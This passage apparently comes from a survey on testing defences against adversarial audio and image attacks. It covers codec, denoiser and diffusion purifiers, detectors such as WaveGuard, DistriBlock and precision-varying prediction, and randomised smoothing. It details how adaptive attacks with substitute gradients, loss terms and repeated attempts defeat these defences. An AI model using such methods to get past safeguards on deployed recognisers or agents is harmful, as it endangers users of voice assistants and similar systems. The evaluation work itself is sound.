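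Prescott and colleagues placed three pretrained codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, at nine depths from two to 32 codebooks. They first ran PGD on the recogniser alone, with 1,000 recordings, and added the codec afterwards. WER tended to be lowest at medium depths, which suggested that the recogniser's owner could choose a depth that removes the perturbation and keeps the speech. Random noise with the same limits on its size had almost no effect at any depth.

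The two adaptive attacks take longer to compute, so Prescott and colleagues ran them on 500 of these recordings. One was BPDA with the identity gradient, combined with a form of EOT. Because the codecs are not random, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the input and averaged the loss over eight noisy copies. This smooths the jumps when a vector switches from one codebook entry to another.

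The other attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the abrupt choice of an entry with a weighted average of all entries in the codebook:

$$\tilde q_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, e_{k,j}, \qquad w_{k,j} = \frac{\exp(-\|r_k - e_{k,j}\|_2^2 / \tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r_k - e_{k,\ell}\|_2^2 / \tau)}.$$

Suppose the remainder is 0.4 and the entries are 0 and 1. The real codec outputs 0. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the imitation weights the entries 0.55 and 0.45 and outputs 0.45. At 0.1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is 0.12. The imitation's output changes smoothly with the input, so the gradient shows which way to push the audio to bring the other entry closer. The attack lowers the temperature from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, which brings the imitation closer to the real codec. Prescott and colleagues then scored the finished audio with the real codec.

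The table gives Whisper's WERs in per cent. The neural codecs and Opus, a conventional format, ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second. MP3 ran at its minimum of 8 kilobits per second.

| Defence | PGD on Whisper alone, cap 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, cap 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, cap 0.01 | BPDA with EOT, cap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 | 104.69 | 107.46 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 | 32.57 | 55.08 |
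| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53 | 7.10 | 11.15 | 24.66 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07 | 7.03 | 8.70 | 16.09 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94 | 7.04 | 10.77 | 23.15 |

At a cap of 0.005, the measured WER was 7.10% with EnCodec and 59.15% with MP3, but the EnCodec figure isn't the worst result possible within that cap. An attack that ignored the codec and had only a fifth of the budget produced a higher WER, 10.53%, and its recordings also fit the larger cap. The 95% confidence intervals, 10.53 ± 0.84 and 7.10 ± 1.00, don't overlap, so the different sample sizes are unlikely to explain the gap. On wav2vec 2.0, the attack with the smaller budget produced the lower WER, 5.67% against 6.93%, so testing only that model would not have revealed the problem.

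Prescott and colleagues found the fault by tracking how far each adaptive attack moved its own loss. BPDA with EOT barely moved its loss, even with large budgets, which is a sign of useless gradients. SoftVQ-PGD moved its loss much further on both recognisers. It computes that loss on the smooth imitation, so it could have moved the loss by fooling only the imitation. But the WERs with the real codec show that SoftVQ-PGD was stronger, since at a cap of 0.005 it generally caused the most errors of the three attacks.

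Running BPDA for longer would probably not have helped. In trials on 50 recordings, varying the number of steps, the number of noisy copies or the strength of the noise did not change the overall pattern. An attack with the wrong gradient can settle on a poor perturbation and still pass the usual test of doubling the steps, so the evaluator has to change how the attack computes its gradient.

SoftVQ-PGD did most of its extra damage at shallow and medium depths, which largely removed the advantage of medium depth. Under this attack, WER in many cases fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, though not for DAC with Whisper. An owner who had picked six codebooks based on the simple PGD test would have a setting that works well only against attackers who ignore the codec.

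The new depth trend may depend partly on the attack. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, and they acknowledge that the same temperature can give sharp weights for one and blurred weights for another. Later codebooks normally encode smaller remainders. If every value in the example above were ten times smaller, the weights at a temperature of 0.1 would be 0.505 and 0.495, and the imitation would hardly resemble the real codec. SoftVQ-PGD might therefore be weakest against deep codecs, which would make WER fall with depth even if the extra codebooks gave no protection. Prescott and colleagues say their results are not worst-case estimates. They also tested only untargeted attacks with a cap on the change to each sample, and only on clear English audiobooks.

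### Vocoders and denoisers

Attacking through a vocoder or denoiser made entirely of neural network layers needs no such approximation. Żelasko and colleagues used PGD with a cap of 0.01 to attack a DeepSpeech 2 recogniser that they had trained on noisy speech and defended with a WaveGAN vocoder. The WER rose from 32.1% when the attack ignored the vocoder to 76.7% when it computed gradients through the vocoder, compared with 97.5% for the original recogniser with no defence.

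This PGD attack took only seven steps, so 76.7% may be far too low. The same vocoder looked even better in front of the Espresso recogniser, with a WER of 7.4% at the same cap, but that attack was computed without the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues did not attack Espresso and the vocoder jointly because the larger model made this too computationally demanding.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the number of attack steps can matter. The recogniser uses a neural network to score each frame and a separate search to find the words. Joshi and colleagues trained a denoiser on many ready-made adversarial examples, each paired with the clean recording. They attacked the denoiser and recogniser together on 100 recordings, using PGD with seven steps and with 500.

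They also tried several kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, which kept training the system on fresh attacks. One version had no denoiser and updated only the recogniser. Two others attacked the denoiser and recogniser together, with one updating both and the other updating only the denoiser. All the defended systems added very weak random noise to the input. The table gives WERs in per cent at a cap of 0.01.

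| System | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53 | 63.63 | 97.81 |
| Denoiser from ready-made examples | 4.63 | 40.61 | 94.05 |
| Fine-tuned recogniser, no denoiser | 4.97 | 40.42 | 68.84 |
| Denoiser and recogniser, both fine-tuned | 5.17 | 12.19 | 62.36 |
| Denoiser and recogniser, only denoiser fine-tuned | 5.70 | 10.29 | 25.40 |

The original denoiser appeared to prevent about a third of the errors when the attack ran for seven steps, but almost none when it ran for 500. The denoiser had learned to remove perturbations from a fixed collection, and the attacker could make new ones that it couldn't remove. Fine-tuning exposed the denoiser to attacks on its current weaknesses, which is probably why it then worked much better.

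The number of steps also affected the comparison between defences. The two jointly attacked versions were within two points of each other after seven steps, but 37 points apart after 500. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can make a recogniser fit the adversarial examples too closely, which would help explain why freezing it worked better. The version with the frozen recogniser also did not output the attacker's sentence, with a WER of 100% against the target.

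The 25.40% figure is only a lower bound, because the attacks aimed to produce a chosen sentence, and an attack that only tried to cause errors might have done more damage. With the noise capped at 0.1, the WER under a 500-step attack was 82.84%, though noise that strong is easy to hear.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion purifier adds noise to its input, then removes it in small steps with a network trained to recover clean data. The added noise is meant to drown out the perturbation so that the network restores only the original. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the method for images as DiffPure. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to sound as AudioPure.

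After $n$ noising steps, the recording becomes

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_n}\, z,$$

where $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\bar\alpha_n$ falls as $n$ grows. AudioPure normally takes three of the 200 steps for which its network was built. With the noise schedule given in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, which uses the same network, $\bar\alpha_3$ is about 0.9994, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. That is 12 times the cap of 0.002 in the main test of AudioPure. Even so, the perturbation can survive, because the noise is random and the perturbation follows a pattern that can add up over thousands of samples.

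Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure with a classifier of single spoken digits, so their score is accuracy, and higher is better. Clean accuracy was 97%. Under 100 steps of PGD with gradients through the purifier, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for adversarial training and 1% for no defence. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps. Averaging the gradient over more random runs made little difference. Under a query attack, AudioPure scored 86% and adversarial training scored 92%.

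This was an unusually thorough test for a speech defence. Wu and colleagues even compared AudioPure with a denoiser fine-tuned in the way Joshi and colleagues proposed, which kept only 41% accuracy under a 70-step attack. But the test provides little evidence about full sentences, because an attack on a sentence can succeed one word at a time, whereas an attack on a digit has to change the whole answer. Purification also seems to reduce accuracy more on sentences. Three purification steps reduced clean accuracy on digits from 100% to 97%, but in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* they reduced character accuracy on long clean clips from 86.1% to 57.9%. The published network may suit isolated digits better than continuous speech.

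### Long, random purifiers and the attacker's gradient

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values from every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2-gigabyte image model that needs up to 25 gigabytes for five steps. Gradients can also shrink towards zero or become extremely large over many steps.

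The tests of DiffPure and AudioPure avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards from the purified output to compute the gradient. It recovers the earlier states along the way instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shorter approximation of the denoising process. The resulting gradient was also approximate, but attacks that used it worked far better.

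Du and colleagues computed the exact gradient with checkpointing. Their attack saves only the images passed between denoising steps. During the backward pass, it reruns each step in turn, takes its derivative and discards the intermediate values. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps the graphics card's memory use constant.

The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, when the attack changes each colour value by at most 8/255. A higher figure makes the defence look stronger.

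| Gradient used by the attack | Source of the result | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, through BPDA with EOT | Du and colleagues | 86.1 |
| Adjoint method | *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | 70.6 |
| Backpropagation through a shorter imitation | Lee and Kim | 46.8 |
| Exact, with checkpointing | Du and colleagues | 42.8 |

The test images and other attack settings differ, so small gaps mean little. But Lee and Kim also ran the adjoint method themselves against the same purifier, and measured 74.4% robust accuracy, compared with 46.8% under their own method. More than a quarter of the images therefore appeared protected only because the adjoint method's gradient was poor.

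*Keep It Real* (2025) describes training a network to mimic a diffusion purifier and taking gradients from that network, but the resulting perturbations did no more harm than random noise. Exact gradients through a purifier with only nine steps lowered worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but the attack took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

Randomness in the purifier makes the results harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier will use. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that accuracy in that setting falls to 16.8%. A real attacker couldn't know fresh random numbers in advance, so this figure isn't an estimate of a deployed system's accuracy under attack. But it suggests that the purifier protects mainly by being unpredictable, and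 much less by removing the perturbation.

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If the attacker tries many perturbations and the evaluator counts the first wrong answer as a success, some of those successes are due to chance. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports an accuracy of 46.9% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and judged each finished image by its average result over 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.6%. Transcripts can't be averaged this way, so a speech evaluator should transcribe each finished recording several times with new noise and report the mean WER.

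A purifier can also fail against changes outside the usual limits. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers on images under an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. These changes look more like natural variation than noise, so the denoiser tends to leave them in place.

All these re-evaluations concern images, and nobody seems to have published a similar one for AudioPure in front of a sentence recogniser. Its 84% may hold up better than DiffPure's result, because errors in the adjoint method have less chance to build up over three steps. Computing the exact gradient also takes much less memory with so few steps, so memory use is not a good reason to skip the test.

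The choice of gradient matters for recent audio defences too. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) purify suspicious recordings before a deepfake detector decides whether the speech is synthetic. In their main tests, the attacker has full access to the detector but doesn't know about the purifier. They report that the defence also remains effective against an attacker who knows about it. The tests of DiffPure show that such a result depends on the quality of the attack's gradients.

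*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents that read web pages as images. Its attack takes exact gradients through the denoising steps and averages over the purifier's noise. Running the attack for longer, with a restart, on a subset of pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, which shows that even an attack with exact gradients can stop too early. Scoring the main results again with 32 fresh noise draws changed them by at most 2.6 points.

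## Testing detectors and randomised defences

To get past a detector, an adversarial recording has to produce the wrong transcript and look normal to the detector. Other defences make random choices, so the same recording can fool the system once and fail the next time. With either kind of defence, an evaluator can easily build a weak attack by mistake and overestimate how well the defence works.

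### An attack with two conditions

Running ready-made adversarial examples through a detector only shows how it copes with attackers who don't know about it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call an attack adaptive if someone designs it after every detail of the defence is fixed, and uses those details. Against a detector, this usually means adding a term to the objective:

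$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta, t) + c_2\,D(x+\delta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence $t$, and $D$ is the detector's suspicion score. An attack succeeds only if the recording produces $t$ and the detector does not flag it. If $c_2$ is too small, the recording produces $t but is flagged, and if $c_2$ is too large, it avoids being flagged only because it no longer produces $t$. Pushing $D$ far below the detector's threshold $T$ wastes part of the perturbation, so $\max(D - T, 0)$ is often a better second term.

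Some detectors calculate $D$ from the recogniser's output probabilities, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. Many others transcribe the recording in two slightly different ways and measure the word or character error rate between the texts. That score has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, like WER itself, so the attacker needs a substitute. The two texts are certain to agree if both equal the target, so the attack can minimise

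$$\ell(f_1(x+\delta), t) + \ell(f_2(x+\delta), t),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two ways of transcribing. Both terms are ordinary training losses.

### Temporal dependency

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, described a detector that transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the full transcript cut to the same length. The first half of an ordinary recording usually gives the same words whether it is transcribed alone or with the rest. In one of their adversarial examples, the full recording was transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", but the first half alone was transcribed as "thes on adequate". Using the first half, the detector had an AUROC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

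Yang and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Perturbing only the first part of the recording produced the target 2% of the time, and attacking the two parts separately before joining them never worked. Their best attempt, the combination attack, optimised the whole recording and its first part together. AUROC fell to 0.607 when the attack and the detector both used the first half, but it was 0.957 when the detector switched to the first two thirds and 0.889 when it picked a random fraction between 20% and 80%. Optimising the attack for three fractions at once lowered the AUROC of the random version to 0.785. Yang and colleagues concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks.

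In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this detector and twelve defences for images. They got past all thirteen, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. They thought the combination attack was almost right, but its success rate made them suspicious. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on the noise, so the attack should always have worked eventually, even if the noise drowned out the speech. It didn't, so something was probably wrong with the attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the single weight that controlled both loss terms, or the code that tightens the noise limit after each success. They couldn't check because the attack's code was not public.

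Their own version worked with a single weight. At each step, it counted the characters in the current transcript of the first part of the audio and took that many characters from the start of the target as the goal for that part. Using the start of the current full transcript instead would have made the two terms conflict, because that text is still changing. To handle random fractions, they attacked the first quarter, half and three quarters at the same time, and found this also worked for fractions in between.

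Every recording then produced the target sentence and passed the check. The largest change to any sample in a recording had a median of 46 on the 16-bit integer scale, compared with 41 without the detector, so the perturbation was only about 1 dB louder. Yang and colleagues had thought of nearly the right attack, but their evaluation lacked a working version of it.

By then the detector had become a standard test for new attacks. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) calls it the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio. It still appears as a baseline, and the 2026 paper on precision-varying prediction reports AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.96 for it. Those figures come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, so they don't contradict the 2020 result.

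### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares the transcript of a recording with the transcript of a distorted copy. Mild distortion should disrupt a finely tuned perturbation while leaving ordinary speech recognisable. Three of the five distortions tested are simple: lowering and restoring the sampling rate, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and damping high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only the loudness in 80 frequency bands and estimates the rest. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then sends random noise through that filter. Against Carlini-Wagner examples made without knowledge of the detector, all five distortions gave an AUROC of at least 0.99.

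In the adaptive test, the attack tried to make DeepSpeech output the same target for the recording and for its distorted copy. It ran for 5,000 steps on each of 100 recordings, and whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly, it cut its noise limit by a fifth. Hussain and colleagues found that the identity gradient described in the last section was good enough for rounding and damping, but useless for Mel inversion and LPC. They therefore wrote differentiable versions of these two, and of the sampling-rate change, for the backward pass. The caps below are on the 16-bit integer scale:

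| Distortion | Starting cap | Mean final peak | Target from recording (%) | Target from distorted copy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 500 | 81 | 100 | – | – |
| Damping | 500 | 92 | 91 | 72 | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | 100 | 81 | 0.11 |
| Sampling rate | 500 | 342 | 100 | 78 | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34 | 0 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 43 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100 | 31 | 0.48 |
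| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100 | 73 | 0.21 |

The damping filter gave almost no protection, since the attacker needed hardly any extra noise to get past it. Mel inversion and LPC withstood attacks with perturbations capped at 500 but failed when the attack could use perturbations of more than 2,000. Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker can bypass these two defences only with clearly audible noise.

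That conclusion depends on how well the attack searched, and the table suggests that it searched poorly. With Mel inversion and a perturbation cap of 500, it got the target from the undistorted recording only 34% of the time, although an attack on the recogniser alone needed a perturbation of just 81. Adding the second loss term had hindered progress on the first. Hussain and colleagues gave both terms equal weight, and other weights or more steps might have worked at lower noise levels. The test therefore can't establish whether any perturbation below 500 can satisfy both conditions.

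The very low AUROCs suggest that the attack was inefficient in another way. At an AUROC of 0.11, the detector usually rated adversarial recordings as less suspicious than clean ones, because their two transcripts matched exactly, while distorting clean audio changed its transcript slightly. The detector tolerates small differences, but the attack reduced its noise only after an exact match. An attacker who accepted a wrong letter or two could probably have used less noise.

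*Catch Me If You Can* (2021) later tested WaveGuard with a black-box attack, which has no access to the recogniser's gradients. The results therefore can't show whether a better white-box search would defeat Mel inversion or LPC at lower noise levels.

### DistriBlock

DistriBlock, the detector based on the recogniser's uncertainty, needs only one transcript. One of its measures is the entropy of the output probabilities at each time step:

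$$H = -\sum_i p(i) \log p(i).$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. With 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1.03. The detector combines the entropies from all time steps into one score, such as their mean, and flags a recording whose score would be unusual for clean speech. Targeted examples tend to make the recogniser's output probabilities less concentrated, which raises the entropy.

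An attacker can compute gradients through these scores directly. Pizarro and colleagues started from examples that already produced the target and ran 1,000 more steps, with a penalty for any difference between the recording's score and the average for clean speech. Averaged over seven recognisers, the accuracy of the simplest version of DistriBlock fell from about 92% to 45%, where guessing gives 50%. The examples also became far noisier, with their average segmental SNR falling from about 22 dB to −1.5 dB.

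The penalty pushes a score towards the average, which is further than the attacker needs, because the score only has to be on the right side of the threshold. Pizarro and colleagues also tried other penalties and settings, which gave quieter examples, but DistriBlock caught most of those. Their results suggest that avoiding an entropy check requires much more noise than avoiding the temporal-dependency check, though the exact amount is uncertain.

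They then added a new check to exploit the noise. It removes frequencies above 7 kHz, applies a denoiser and compares the transcripts before and after. This identified the adaptive examples with an average accuracy of 92% to 97% for three of the five detector versions they tested, and 88% to 90% for the other two. But the attack did not target the new check, which is essentially WaveGuard with a different filter. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, if a defence changes after an evaluation, the next attack has to target the changed version. Here that would mean adding a third loss term, for the transcript of the filtered audio.

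DistriBlock is also much weaker against untargeted attacks. Pizarro and colleagues wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 1% but also required the detector to catch at least half of the attacks. To catch that many, the simplest version wrongly flagged 49% of clean recordings on average.

### Precision-varying prediction

A neural network can do its arithmetic in several number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but rounds more coarsely, and FP16 covers a narrower range. The choice makes almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary speech. Whisper, after fine-tuning in FP32, had a WER of 2.03% on clean LibriSpeech recordings when run in any of the three formats.

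Adversarial examples are more sensitive. In precision-varying prediction (PVP), Pizarro and colleagues switch formats at random so that an attacker can't prepare for one of them. They made Carlini-Wagner examples from 100 LibriSpeech recordings for Whisper at FP32. These are the results for the same examples in each format, compared with the attacker's target:

| Format when transcribing | WER against target (%) | Sentences that missed the target (%) |
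|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00 | 0 |
| BF16 | 66.14 | 61 |
| FP16 | 79.48 | 72 |
| Chosen at random | 47.25 | 43.8 |

A format change that ordinary users would never notice disrupted most of the attacks. Such small rounding differences probably matter because Carlini-Wagner examples barely succeed. Pizarro and colleagues report a WER of 79.48% against the target but none against the true transcript for these examples, so the defence may have led Whisper to output other wrong text instead of the speaker's words.

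PVP can also detect attacks. It transcribes each recording in all three formats and averages the WER over the three pairs of transcripts. A high average suggests an attack. On English speech, AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the CTC models and an older type of encoder-decoder, but only 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper.

An attacker who knows about PVP can optimise for all the formats together:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\| + c \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \ell(f_p(x+\delta), t),$$

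where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of formats. Pizarro and colleagues ran this attack for 1,000 steps on three German CTC models, and it produced the exact target every time. They also ran adaptive attacks on DistriBlock's entropy score and on two combinations of the methods. The joint score uses the entropy and the disagreement between transcripts. The multi-precision version uses the entropy in each of the three formats. The ranges cover the three models:

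| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | Segmental SNR, adaptive attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 |
| Joint score | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 |
| Multi-precision | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 |

PVP alone detected the adaptive attack no better than guessing. Evading it required noise only 1.0 to 2.4 dB louder than that of ordinary attacks on the same models, which had segmental SNRs of 19.0 to 20.0 dB. The multi-precision version didn't detect the adaptive examples either, but the attacker had to add 16 to 20 dB of noise, which lowered the segmental SNR to −0.54 dB in the most extreme case.

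The abstract lists "resistance to adaptive threats" among the findings. Its narrower claim, that the combined defence forces attackers to use very noticeable noise, fits the results. The word "resistance" alone doesn't convey that the attack always reached its target or that PVP failed on its own, though the main text reports both. The main text also says that people would easily hear the noise, but it reports no listening test. The adaptive tests didn't include Whisper.

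The attacker might need less noise than these figures suggest. The adaptive attack had 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary one, and it did not fully fool two of the detectors, which still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70. A longer search could produce quieter examples, or ones that fool those two detectors more often.

The successful attack also had a precedent. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested several image defences, including EMPIR, in which three networks with different numerical precisions vote on each image. They averaged the networks' output probabilities, ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, and reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

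### Random defences and repeated attempts

Testing a defence with a random component requires changes to both the attack and the score. At every step, the attack should average gradients over several random runs (expectation over transformation). Tramèr and colleagues describe an image defence whose adaptive test instead averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that didn't account for the randomness. That test was hardly more effective than an attack that ignored the defence, which they treat as a warning sign.

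The mean WER over repeated runs, which the last section recommended for purifiers, estimates the expected WER of a single attempt. But an attacker may be able to try many times and may need only one success. For example, someone attacking a home assistant could replay the same clip until the assistant unlocks the door.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) analyse repeated attacks on image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a random defence classifies an image correctly with probability $p$, and its runs are independent, it gets all $N$ attempts right with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.9$, the attacker has a 35% chance of never succeeding in ten attempts. A defence that always uses the same noise gives the same answer every time, so repeating the attempt doesn't help. Lucas and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 by classifying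 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the random defence fell below that of an otherwise identical defence with fixed noise.

PVP has the same weakness. If the system picks each of its three formats equally often, an example that works only at FP32 still has a one-in-three chance of succeeding on each attempt. After five attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (2/3)^5$, or 87%, even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

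An average success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by repeating an attack. Suppose an attack works in 10% of runs. If one recording in ten always works and the others never do, repeating them achieves nothing. But if every recording works 10% of the time, ten attempts give each a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator should therefore report the success rate for each recording and the probability of at least one success after a stated number of attempts.

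Fixing the random numbers is also a useful check on the attack. When Lucas and colleagues did this for the image purifier DiffPure, accuracy under attack was 67%, compared with 88% when the noise was fresh. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%. An attacker could easily average over two known patterns, so much of that increase probably came from the attack's poor handling of randomness. Later tests of DiffPure, described in the last section, support this explanation because they found much lower accuracies. In their LPC test, Hussain and colleagues likewise gave the attack the random numbers that the detector would use.

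### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is unusual among random defences because it can come with a mathematical guarantee. For a classifier $f$, it adds random noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the class that wins most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr[f(x + \eta) = k].$$

If a perturbation is small compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered input cover almost the same range of values, so no classifier can treat the two sets very differently. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

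$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The guarantee covers every possible attack within that limit, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for one.

Olivier and Raj (2021) adapted randomised smoothing to speech in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. Majority voting suits a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list, but a recogniser can output an enormous number of different sentences. In their tests, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no sentence had a majority. They solved this with ROVER, an older program that aligns several transcripts and votes on each word. If three runs give "unlock the font door", "unlock a front door" and "unlock the front doors", the result is "unlock the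 front door", which none of the runs produced.

They also fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech, and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD that averaged 16 gradients at each step. These are WERs in per cent on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, with each WER limited to 100%:

| System | Clean | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8 | 63 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
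| Noise (σ = 0.02), fine-tuning, one run | 19 | 35 | 46 | 64 | 77 | 100 |
| Noise (σ = 0.02), fine-tuning, vote over 16 runs | 14 | 34 | 46 | 60 | 77 | 100 |

The defence roughly halves the WER at 35 and 30 dB. Voting helps mainly on clean speech. At 25 dB the defended recogniser still has a WER of 60%, and Olivier and Raj put the limit of what people can easily hear at around 20 to 25 dB. They describe their strongest defence as robust to all attacks with inaudible noise, but this description fits the targeted attack better. With the defence, the Carlini-Wagner method needed an SNR of 8 dB to get most of its target words into the transcript, compared with 27 dB without it.

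The table contains ordinary test results, which a stronger attack could make worse. To get a guarantee, Olivier and Raj turned transcription into a yes-or-no question. They fix a sentence $s$, such as the result of the vote, and a limit $k$, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER below $k$ when compared with $s$. If the answer is yes with probability $p > 0.5$, it remains yes with a probability above 0.5 for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

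$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This guarantee is much weaker than a limit on the WER that evaluations report. The sentence $s$ is the system's own output, so if it is wrong, the guarantee protects a wrong transcript. The guarantee also applies to a single noisy run, and it doesn't limit the WER of nearly half of the runs. If 51% of them had a WER of 10% and the other 49% fell into loops with a WER of 300%, the condition would hold at $k = 20\%$, but the mean WER would be 152%. A classifier avoids this problem because the error on a single answer can't exceed 100%, and the vote discards the minority answers.

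Estimating $p$ with enough confidence also takes tens of thousands of runs for each recording, which Olivier and Raj could not do in a reasonable time. For a five-second clip, 20,000 runs would mean transcribing about 28 hours of audio.

Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee would cover very little. A five-second clip with an RMS level of 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 28. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.026, so the guarantee applies only to perturbations at least 61 dB quieter than the speech. Raising $p$ to 0.999 extends it to 53 dB. Longer recordings weaken the guarantee, because the L2 norm of a steady hiss grows with the length of the clip while $R$ stays the same. The attacks in the table start at 35 dB, where the perturbation has about eight times the amplitude that the guarantee allows at $p = 0.999$.

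## Attacks transferred from a separately trained model

Most of the attacks described so far require the parameters of the system under attack. A transfer attack requires only the parameters of a surrogate, which can be any public recogniser. Testing against transfer attacks takes little work because the same recordings can be reused for any number of defences, but a low WER in such a test is easy to misread.

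### Running a transfer test

1. Choose one or more surrogates, using only what a real attacker would know about the target.
2. Tune the attack's settings on separate recordings, judging them by the surrogate's errors alone. A tester who picks the settings that work best on the target is simulating an attacker who can query it.
3. Compute the perturbations and confirm that they work on the surrogate.
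4. Save the altered recordings in the file format that the target accepts, and change nothing after that.
5. Play the files to the defended target with its usual preprocessing and decoder settings. Play them to the same target without the defence too, along with clean recordings and random noise of equal strength.

Attacking the undefended target shows whether the attack can transfer at all. Suppose the defended system has a WER of 8% under attack. If the undefended version's WER is 60% under the same attack, the defence prevented most of the errors. If it is 9%, the attack barely works on this type of model, and the test provides almost no evidence about the defence.

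Researchers use the word "transfer" for three tests that differ greatly in difficulty. In the easiest, the surrogate is an undefended copy of the target. For example, the attacker uses the public Whisper-small, and the target is Whisper-small with a filter in front of it or after adversarial training. With a filter, this is the same as adding a preprocessing defence after the attack, since the recogniser's parameters haven't changed. A harder test uses a target of another size from the same family, such as Whisper-large. The hardest uses a target with a different architecture and different training. (A target fine-tuned from the surrogate, the subject of the next section, is also a close relative.)

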